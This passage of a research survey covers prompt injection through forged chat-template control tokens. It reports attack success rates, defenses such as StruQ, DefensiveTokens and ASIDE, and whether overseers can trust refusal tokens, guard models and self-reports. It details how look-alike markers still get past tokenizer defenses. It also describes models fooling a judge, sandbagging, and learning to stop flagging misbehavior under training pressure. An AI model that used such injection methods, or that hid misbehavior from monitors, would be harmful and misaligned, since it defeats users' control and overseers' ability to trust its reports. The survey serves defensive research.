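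The setup let an attacker insert any text into a tool result, but not a reserved id, and the software did not escape special characters as AgentDojo normally does. A stricter test put tool results in JSON and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks in the attack text. The ratio in that test was 82.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 83.6 percent for Claude Opus 5. With AgentDojo's default format, it was 86.6 percent for GPT-5.4, but the attack did not succeed against Claude Opus 5. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect whether an attack succeeds.

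Many AgentDojo attacks ask for something obviously suspicious. Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test that drew both the user's and the attacker's requests from the same pool of tasks, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. Attacks succeeded 72.5 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95 percent of the time against every other model tested.

### Comparing the model's belief with the record

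The serving software always has access to the true source of a message. If it can also detect which source the model has inferred, it can flag any mismatch.

Edelman and colleagues first did this by asking the model who had sent each passage. The answers revealed every successful attack in one test, but asking about every passage takes a lot of computation. Attackers who expected the question could also influence the answer. When they did, detection fell to 25 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and to almost nothing for Gemma 4 31B.

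Linear probes took less compute and were harder to fool. Edelman and colleagues trained them to judge, at every token, whether the text came from a tool. The training conversations had normal role markers, but their messages were random tokens that gave no clue to the speaker, so the probes had to learn from the traces the markers left in the model's internal vectors. The software checks each tool result and raises an alarm if the probe's score for any token suggests another speaker. Because a single token can trigger the alarm, an attacker can't hide a short forged message in a long, harmless page.

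The probes caught more than 99 percent of successful attacks on both models without a false alarm. They outperformed both probes trained on examples of attacks and the best of over a hundred probes based on Ye and colleagues' method, which uses single messages instead of whole conversations. The test included 2,156 clean cases. If these were independent, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 clean cases would have about a 12 percent chance of producing no false alarms, so a busy service would need a larger test.

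The evidence covers two open-weight models and none of the six in the AgentDojo table. Edelman and colleagues report no test against attackers who optimize their text to evade the probe. The method also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so a developer who uses a model through an API must rely on the provider to run it. It can detect only role spoofing. If a web page persuades the model to do something while the model still recognizes it as a web page, the probe's output matches the record and the method raises no alarm.

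## Forged control tokens and defenses against them

Outside text can forge a control token in two ways. It can contain the marker's exact characters, which the tokenizer converts to the reserved id, or it can merely look like a marker and reach the model as ordinary tokens. (Lee and colleagues tested both cases when a caller typed their inoculation token.) A tokenizer can prevent the first kind of forgery because it determines which ids the model receives, but it can't prevent the second, since a model may treat many different texts as the start of a new turn.

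### Encoding markers as ordinary text

The standard defense against forged ids is to encode any marker in untrusted text as ordinary pieces. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the available settings. Hugging Face's tokenizers do this with the split_special_tokens option, and OpenAI's tiktoken library has a disallowed_special option that hosted services can use to reject text containing a marker. Neither setting protects a developer who leaves it off. In vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models, all six markers that Zhan and colleagues tried reached the model as reserved ids when they appeared in a user message or a tool result.

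The software has to do this while it can still identify the source of each piece of text. If it first joins everything into one string, the tokenizer can't distinguish a forged marker from a real one. Zhan and colleagues therefore encode the trusted parts normally, encode the untrusted part with a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't recognize markers, and then join the lists of ids. The text stays the same, so a web page about chat templates remains readable.

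The defense has little effect on normal use. It changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0 percent of ordinary tasks with it and 64.9 percent without it, though the test was too small to reliably detect differences under about 14 points.

### The same characters with different ids

Zhan and colleagues tested how much a forged marker's reserved id contributes to an attack by giving models the same characters with different ids. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a tool the attacker chose. In each case, the tool result imitated the start of a new system message. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool.

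Splitting the markers into ordinary pieces also made each prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which could have affected the model by itself. Zhan and colleagues added a control that kept the reserved ids and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt had as many tokens as the one with split markers. The table compares this control with ordinary encoding. In the "plain labels" column, the attack used role names in plain words instead of markers. Each row covers 400 cases and gives success rates in percent.

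| Model | Attacker's aim | Reserved ids, length matched | Ordinary ids | Plain labels | Difference due to ids, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | harmful action | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | stealing data | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harmful action | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | stealing data | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | harmful action | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
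| Seed-OSS-36B | stealing data | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | harmful action | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | stealing data | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, ordinary encoding cut the success rate by 39 to 66 points. The extra length changed it by less than 2 points. On Llama and Seed-OSS, forged markers without their ids had a lower success rate than plain labels.

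Qwen3-8B was different because it recognized the forged turn from the text. Attacks aimed at harmful actions succeeded only 8 points less often with ordinary ids than with reserved ids. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning, the gap grew to 50 points, because the success rate fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent with ordinary ids and rose slightly with reserved ids. The model apparently needs to reason to infer a new turn from ordinary text, but not to respond to the reserved id.

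An earlier paper by Xinhao Deng and colleagues reported that splitting the markers on Qwen3-8B barely changed the probability of the attacker's tool call, which moved from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that result on Qwen, but on Llama the probability fell by 40 points. The probability on Qwen was too close to its maximum to reflect a large change in how often complete attacks succeeded.

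The effect comes from the learned embedding that the token id selects. On Llama, attacks still succeeded 96.1 percent of the time when the markers were given the embedding of a different control token, but only 58.4 percent of the time when they were given the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker.

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, strengthens this effect. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions, measuring how much the reserved ids raised the score of the attacker's tool relative to the user's. With tuning, this advantage rose from 0.15 to 7.82 in Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 in Qwen3-8B and from −2.60 to 0.33 in Seed-OSS-36B. This is probably because reserved markers appear in instruction tuning only where a turn really begins or ends, so the model learns to treat them as reliable signs of a turn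 boundary.

The ids had a smaller effect in complete agent tasks. On 409 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, the effect was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B.

### Tool markers that the standard option misses

Hugging Face's option covers only tokens that a model's configuration file declares "special". Many developers declare their role markers this way but not the markers around tool calls and tool results, so the option leaves the tool markers intact without reporting an error.

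Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the models, the option missed at least one tool-use or reasoning marker that an attacker could insert. The configurations for Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss did not have this gap.

On the four models tested, attacks that used only the missed tool markers succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 points more often when the markers were encoded as reserved ids. They were still 18 to 51 points less successful than attacks that imitated a system message. A developer can block the missed markers by removing every added token from the list that the tokenizer looks for in untrusted text. A cruder fix is to call the tokenizer's merging step directly, but this skips the step that prepares the text, so leading spaces and emoji are lost.

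### Why look-alike text still works

Even with ordinary encoding, an attacker can still write altered versions of the markers. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 such versions on each model, none of which produced a reserved id. They chose the best version on one set of cases and tested it on another. The table gives the attacker's best success rate for harmful actions, in percent.

| Model | No defense | Ordinary encoding, six simple alterations | Ordinary encoding, best alteration found |
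|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

Against an attacker who searches, the defense therefore removed only 1.6 to 12.2 points. This helps explain how frontier models in Edelman and colleagues' tests could give a forged request much of a real user's authority even though the attacker could not insert a reserved id. A reserved id makes a simple forgery much stronger, but a well-made imitation can work without one.

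Ye and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They find that role tags and writing style feed into similar internal features, and that injected text gains the user's privileges when the model represents it as a user's message. If so, the tokenizer can remove forged role tags but not an imitated writing style. Reasoning may help frontier models recognize imitations, as it did Qwen3-8B. However, Zhan and colleagues did not test hosted models, which accept only strings, so outsiders can't choose the token ids.

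Ordinary encoding is still worth using because it requires no training and stops attackers from copying a marker. The other defenses are meant to make the model ignore imitations or to give it information about the text's source that attackers can't imitate by writing text.

### Escaping in prompt templates

Some applications build a prompt by inserting a document into a text template. Handlebars, the default template format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, normally escapes the inserted text by replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes. Web developers use escaping to stop outside text from acting as HTML, and a developer might expect it to stop forged role markers as well.

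Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested six styles of forged marker and a control without markers. Escaping altered every marker in the three styles built from angle brackets. It left a third of the markers intact in a fourth style, which uses both angle and square brackets, and every marker intact in the two styles that use colons or Markdown headings.

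Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, with and without escaping. The table shows how often the model abandoned its task and followed the injected instruction, averaged over all seven versions.

| Model | Without escaping, percent | With escaping, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97 | 91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced the success rate of injections in one angle-bracket style from 56 to 12 percent, but injections in the colon style succeeded every time with or without escaping. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed 96 percent of injected instructions that had no markers at all, so escaping could make little difference.

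The application in this test sent its own instructions and the untrusted document in a single user message, so no genuine role token separated them. Sending them as separate messages gives the model that separation, which escaping can't do.

### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines reserved tokens with training. The application passes its instruction and the untrusted data separately, and the software puts reserved delimiters around each. A filter deletes any copies of the delimiters from the data and repeats until nothing changes, because a deletion can create a new match. For example, deleting "cat" once from "ccatat" leaves "cat".

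The model then learns to follow only the instruction in the first part. Half of the training examples are unchanged. In a quarter, the data ends with an instruction taken from another example. In the remaining quarter, the data contains a fake reply and then another instruction, separated by random imitation delimiters. Examples without a data part stay unchanged. The correct output is always the answer to the original instruction.

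Chen and colleagues tested Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with 208 prompts. The comparison models had ordinary instruction tuning and text delimiters. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the delimiters | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Near copies, best variant | 96 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| Text refined by another language model | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
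| Text optimized using the model's weights | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

StruQ stopped nearly all attacks that used forged delimiters, but attack text optimized for each prompt still succeeded more than half the time. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Llama's win rate against a reference model went from 67.2 to 67.6 percent, and Mistral's went from 80.0 to 78.7 percent.

The reserved ids contributed little to the measured protection. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary text delimiters but kept the filter and the training, attacks with forged delimiters still succeeded only 1 percent of the time. Llama's win rate in that version was 66.0 percent, slightly lower than with reserved delimiters.

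The choice of training examples mattered more. In a test with text delimiters and no filter, the best of several simple attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time on the undefended model. Training on added instructions alone cut the success rate to 16 percent, and including fake replies cut it to 0. But training the model to reject inputs with unfamiliar delimiters raised the rate to 70 percent.

StruQ requires the application to separate instructions from data. That is easy for a program that summarizes emails, but a person typing into a chatbot rarely labels which parts of a message are instructions.

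### Learned defensive tokens

StruQ's training changes the model for everyone who uses it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead freezes the model and trains five new embeddings on the same kind of examples. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, for a total of 20,480 trainable values. The software puts the five tokens before the whole prompt only when a developer wants protection.

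With the new embeddings, attacks on a benchmark of 31,000 cases succeeded 0.24 percent of the time on average across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded 0.20 to 0.51 percent of the time against defenses that changed the weights, and more than 11 percent of the time against written warnings and other prompt-based defenses. When an attacker had full knowledge of the new embeddings and optimized the text of the attack, it succeeded 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent without a defense.

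Chen and colleagues included forged replies with imitation delimiters in a smaller test of three attack types. They report only the success rate of the most successful type for each model, which fell from between 51.4 and 93.3 percent to between 0.5 and 4.8 percent, so forged replies can't have succeeded more often than that. But the forged replies in their examples imitate a generic text format, so the results don't show how well the tokens protect against imitations of the model's own role markers.

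Ordinary wording probably can't reproduce these tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values of the numbers in a learned embedding add up to about 4,300 on average, compared with 34 for an ordinary token. The position matters too. With five tokens at the end of the prompt instead of the start, no attack in the small test succeeded, but the model's win rate on ordinary requests fell from 28.5 to 5.1 percent. (SafeToken, by contrast, worked at the start of the reasoning and failed in front of the prompt.)

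### Marking the source of every token

A boundary token labels a whole message at a single point, so the model has to carry that information across everything that follows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, attach the source to every token instead. They learn one extra vector for each of four sources (system, user, data and model output), and the software adds it to each token's embedding:

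e_i = E[x_i] + S[s_i]

Here x_i is the token's id and s_i is its source. The word "delete" therefore enters the model as a different vector in an email than in a user's request. An attacker controls x_i but not s_i, so a forged marker in an email still carries the label for data.

The method adds few parameters (4 × 4,096 = 16,384 in a model with 4,096-number embeddings), but the model must learn what the labels mean. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B either on ordinary examples or on a set that also included attacks. The table shows the percentage of forged replies that succeeded. The new type of attack puts the forged text at both the beginning and the end of the data, while the attacks used in training put it only at the end.

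| Training data | Attack type | Text delimiters | Reserved delimiters | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | familiar | 95.2 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary examples | new | 98.1 | 87.0 | 65.9 |
| Attacks included | familiar | 29.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacks included | new | 14.4 | 8.7 | 0.5 |

Reserved delimiters offered little protection when the training data contained no attacks. Segment embeddings helped more, but forged replies still succeeded most of the time. Both methods worked well when the training data included attacks, and segment embeddings were clearly better only against the new type of attack.

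*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a vector. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at a right angle to it. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn to use it.

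Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary examples without attacks. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of instructions hidden in data. The standard models also had reserved delimiters and a prompt that identified which part was data.

| Test set | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6 | 28.1 |
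| StruQ, new attacks | 45 | 36 |

The reductions varied widely between models. On the familiar StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 33.4 to 9.6 percent in Mistral 7B but only from 44.3 to 43.7 percent in Llama 2 7B. The StruQ tests follow Wu and colleagues' design, which includes forged replies. But the main results combine all the attacks in each set, so they don't show how well ASIDE works against forged markers alone.

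ASIDE's effect seems to come from the rotation. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected text the unrotated embeddings normally used for instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often.

The ASIDE results are less favorable to segment embeddings than Wu and colleagues' results. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, segment embeddings reduced the average success of familiar attacks on Llama 2 13B from 49.4 to 33.7 percent after training on ordinary examples. In the ASIDE comparison, the rate fell only from 45.3 to 44.2 percent. The training data and settings differed, so the benefit may depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Another possible reason is that the added vector fades in later layers. A linear classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input with either ASIDE or segment embeddings, but in later layers its accuracy with segment embeddings dropped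 to roughly that of a standard model.

The gap in position numbers that Wang and colleagues tested also marks where text comes from. They add a constant d to the position number of every token from the user's message onward. If the system message ends at position 8, the next token moves from position 9 to 9 + d, while the order within each message stays the same. Text in a message can't create such a gap, so a forged boundary would lack it. They tested the method against attempts to extract the system prompt, but this did not show whether the model would ignore a forged marker.

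## What an overseer can read from a control token

Even when the software can rule out forgery, an overseer still has to work out what a control token reveals about the model. The software can log each appearance of the token as an event, or compare the token's probability with a threshold. If training created a new embedding, the overseer can examine its learned meaning, for example by asking the model to describe it. The table lists what would make each reading faithful.

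| Reading | Calibration | Causal link | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The token appears when the thing it marks happens, and rarely otherwise | Forcing or blocking the token changes the later text, or one internal state produces both | This still holds after training that rewards or penalizes the token |
| Probability | Of the cases with a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent turn out as predicted | Whatever raises the probability also makes the behavior more likely | The same threshold still catches the same share of cases |
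| Meaning | The description fits what the token does on new prompts | The description has the same effect when it replaces the token | The description changes if further training changes the token's effect |

### Events in a log

Refusal and red flag tokens give the software one kind of event to log. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, trained models to produce a more detailed log by writing a safe, unsafe or rethink token after each step of their reasoning. The software hides unsafe steps from users. Part of the training loss is

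−log [p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)],

where p⁺ is the probability of the correct token and p⁻ that of its opposite. One type of attack, written by another language model, succeeded 52 percent of the time against the original Llama 3 8B and 1 percent against the trained version. But attack success doesn't show how often a step marked safe was safe. A guard model helped label the training data, so the token partly predicts that guard's verdict.

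Guo and colleagues tested how well their uncertainty marker identified wrong answers. Their full system combined the marker with a small classifier that read the model's internal vectors around it. Training raised the share of flagged answers that were wrong from 53.5 to 83.2 percent, and the share of wrong answers that the system flagged from 15.1 to 88.2 percent.

An overseer can learn about the later text from a logged token even if the token doesn't cause that text, as long as the internal state behind the token also shapes it. Guo and colleagues found that training changed the model's predictions both at the marker and at the words around it. They tentatively concluded that the marker exposes a state spread over the surrounding text.

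Other experiments show that this link can be missing, so an overseer could read a signal accurately and still learn little about what the model will do. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) took the internal vector from just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned one candidate answer and inserted it just before the model mentioned another. The model then named the first candidate instead in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without the swap. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), models reasoned about images partly in learned vectors instead of words, and replacing those vectors with random noise hardly changed the answers.

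Neither experiment used control tokens. The simplest way to test whether a control token causes a behavior is to force or block the token. Blocking the refusal token prevented some, but not most, of Llama 3 8B's refusals, so the token was only one of their causes.

### Probabilities and thresholds

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

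ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b of the N predictions fall into bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a guard model gives 60 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 80 percent are correct, and 40 verdicts with a confidence of 0.60, of which 60 percent are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Guard models often give their verdict as a single token, and its probability tends to be too extreme. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several guards gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100 percent confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards, but their confidence was less reliable than that of a guard built differently.

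A poorly calibrated probability can still be useful if it ranks cases well, because an operator can find a suitable threshold by testing. This fails when nearly all the scores are the same. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) studied a guard that reasons in writing before it produces a verdict token. The token's probability was 0 or 1 in 99.8 percent of cases. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Sampling the reasoning several times would add little information, because two samples led to the same verdict in 97.5 percent of text cases.

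A second guard, which produced a harm probability without reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3 percent. When it referred the least confident half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 percent.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a whole reply and does not directly train the probability of the verdict. *GuardianBench* (2026) therefore added a loss on the difference between the log probabilities of the "Unsafe" and "Safe" verdicts. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues built calibration into the reward instead. Their model stated a confidence p after each answer and received a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. Training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. The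 model wrote its confidence in ordinary digits, but a developer could apply the same rule to a control token's probability.

### What a template token reveals

Even a well-calibrated probability can predict something other than what the overseer wants to know. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, 2026) tested whether a model's internal vectors reveal that a request is harmful or only that the model is about to refuse it. They read the vectors at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the reply. For a given model, that template token is the same for every request, but its vectors depend on all the preceding text, and the model uses them to choose the first word of its reply.

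Their main reader, Latent Guard, compares the vector h_l in each layer with two averages, μ_l⁺ for harmful requests that the model refused and μ_l⁻ for harmless ones that it answered:

score = (1/n) Σ_l [cos(h_l, μ_l⁺) − cos(h_l, μ_l⁻)],

where n is the number of layers, counting the input embedding as one. The test set contained 2,248 requests, with harmful ones reworded or disguised and harmless ones made to look suspicious. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set the reader's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5 percent. The table gives medians over 15 models.

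| What flags the request | Harmful requests caught, percent | Link to the model's own decision, Π |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | 32 | 1 |
| Probability that the reply opens like a refusal | 31 | 0.49 |
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | 23 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Latent Guard, template token | 44 | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40 | 0 |

(The range in the third row covers all the readers at that position.)

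To calculate Π, Mishra and colleagues took two models, A and B, and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the chance that A's score ranks a random request that A refused above a random one that A answered, and define π_BA in the same way for B. Then

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both scores depend only on the request, they rank the requests identically. Since A refused exactly the requests that B answered, π_AB = 0.7 would then mean π_BA = 0.3, and Π = 0. A positive Π means that each score follows its own model's decisions.

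The reader at the template token caught more harmful requests than the model's refusals did, but the high Π suggests that it was reading the model's decision. Readers designed to detect refusal did about equally well. A simple classifier trained at the same position got worse with more examples of harm. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer.

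Part of the gain also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched replies for set phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. But the reader also flagged some requests that the model fully answered, so it may be detecting more than the model's decision.

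A template-token reader tends to repeat the model's mistakes. Qwen3-8B at first refused to write a "3-step plan to assassinate procrastination", and the reader flagged that request too. Gemma 3 12B answered a request for fraud techniques presented as fraud prevention, and the reader did not flag that request.

A separate guard model isn't fully independent of the model it monitors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that seven monitors, including four separate guard models, caught harmful requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often when the model refused them as when it answered them. Both the model and the monitors reacted to how explicit a request's purpose was.

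The probability of a refusal token probably has the same weakness, since the model computes it from the final vector at the template token. The software can use it to detect early that the model is about to refuse, but not as an independent check on the request. Unlike with role probes, the software has no record of the correct answer to compare with the model's judgment.

### Asking the model what a token means

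In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain what its learned embeddings mean, since people can't read them directly. They added new words, or neologisms, to Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only the embeddings of those words. The neologisms were input-side tokens, which the model could accept as input but not generate.

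Hewitt and colleagues trained each new word to stand for one behavior, such as flattering the user or answering in a single sentence. The word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single". Every training prompt was a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer". They used 2,100 examples per word and a variant of DPO that favored a reply with the behavior over the model's usual reply.

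Next, they had the model describe each word, which they call self-verbalization. They asked it for synonyms and asked it 12 open questions, such as what replies of this kind are like. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into one long description. None of the training examples had described the words' meanings.

A description can sound plausible and still be wrong, so they tested each one with a plug-in evaluation, putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. They measured the effect as

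gap closed = (score − original score) / (training score − original score),

where the training score is the average for the example replies. The table gives the results in percent.

| Trained behavior | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
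| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap, the long descriptions 83 percent and the first synonyms 25 percent. The new word for long answers closed only 36 percent. The new word for frequent use of "like" worked well, but its description closed only 32 percent. That description described a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and mentioned "like" only among other informal fillers.

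Some of the synonyms probably reflect an embedding's starting point more than what it learned. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone".

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate either. The description for wrong answers closed 127 percent of the gap, more than the word itself, but it included an instruction to reply often with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but in a different way from a fluent answer with a factual error. The plug-in evaluation only checks whether the description has the same effect as the word on one score, so an overseer would also have to compare the replies.

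A description can also seem wrong to people but work on models. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in its list. The etymology was invented, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. This closed 65 percent of the gap between Gemma's original average and the training examples' average of 1.2. The same word cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had no access to the new embedding. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, and an overseer who rejected every odd description would miss them.

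A word's effect can also depend on the sentence around it. New words trained on one phrasing of the request closed an average of 75 percent of the gap across four phrasings. Longer training on 16 phrasings, with a penalty on unusually large embeddings, raised this to 105 percent.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Their word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap, and their word for answers suited to children closed 69.2 percent. The model gave sensible synonyms for the second word, such as "childlike" and "simple", but sometimes described that word using invented ones like "poornessily". The researchers did not run a plug-in evaluation on these descriptions.

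An overseer could ask a model the same questions about SafeToken or the defensive tokens, since their learned embeddings also have no written definition.

### Reassuring tokens and training pressure

Unless a handler enforces the token, a model could generate a reassuring one and then act otherwise.

Models' statements about themselves in ordinary language sometimes don't match their behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that behaved harmfully while identifying as an aligned AI. Self-reports can still be informative on average. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.79 between how harmful 15 models rated themselves and how harmful they were. But even with a high correlation across models, an individual harmful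 model could rate itself as safe.

Training can encourage this kind of mismatch. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability m and flags a share f of its misbehavior. If each act of misbehavior earns a reward b and each flag costs c, the expected reward is

m(b − cf).

With b = 1, c = 3 and f = 0.9, each act of misbehavior loses 1.7 on average, so the model does better if it stops. It does better still if it always misbehaves and never flags it, which gains 1 each time. A penalty on the flag therefore gives the model an incentive to stop flagging as well as to stop misbehaving. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studied a similar problem, in which training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading detection.

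One way to avoid this incentive is to reward the report separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write a confession after its answer. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer.

In one test, the model had to write sentences of a set length, and a weak judge graded both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100 percent. Barak and colleagues think honesty was the easier way to earn the reward. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the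 time.

In most of Barak and colleagues' other tests, the model admitted bad behavior more often after confession training. It did worse in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a restriction on its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody asked about.

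*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) used a tool call for the report, which is closer to a control token. The method cut undetected misbehavior by GPT-4.1 from 56 to 6 percent, but prompts optimized against the method made it less effective. That test did not cover training that penalizes the report.

No published test appears to show whether a reserved control token remains accurate when training penalizes it. The red flag experiments came closest, but they tested whether harmful fine-tuning damaged the token, without rewarding the model for suppressing it. A direct test would penalize the token during reinforcement learning and measure the misbehavior independently. If the token became rarer and the misbehavior did not, the model would have learned to misbehave without emitting the token. For now, developers have good reason to keep these tokens out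 of the reward for the main task and use them only for monitoring.

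## Control tokens compared with instructions in ordinary language

A developer who wants one-sentence answers can write "Answer in one sentence" in the prompt or train a token to have the same effect. The token has only one form, whereas a model may respond differently to two instructions that mean the same thing. The token also starts without the associations a word like "short" has from pretraining.

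But those associations are also the main argument for using words. A model can follow "Answer in French, in one sentence, unless the user asks for a list" without any examples, while a new token has only the meaning it learned in training. An operator can also change an instruction by editing it. Lee and colleagues have found no way to move their inoculation token's line between hazardous and harmless text for a particular deployment without marking the data and training the model again.

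The token's single form also has limited benefit, because the sentence around it can vary. Hewitt and colleagues found that their new words worked less well in phrasings absent from training.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same examples, one with the token and the other with a phrase in its place. It would then test both on tasks, wordings and combinations of behaviors that were not in the training data. If only the token is trained, it may perform better because of the training rather than because it is a token.

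A third version could use a random string of ordinary characters. Like a new token, the string has no prior meaning, but it has no id of its own. Testing it would help separate the effect of the reserved id from the effect of the phrase's meaning.

### Steering tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) compared tokens with instructions on a large scale, but trained only the tokens. They used 15 behaviors that software can check, including answering in Spanish, writing 10 to 50 words and using only capital letters.

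To train a steering token, they gave a frozen model the same question x in two forms, one followed by a written instruction and the other by the token. Training changed only the token's embedding, to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions,

L = KL(p(y | x, instruction) ‖ p(y | x, token)),

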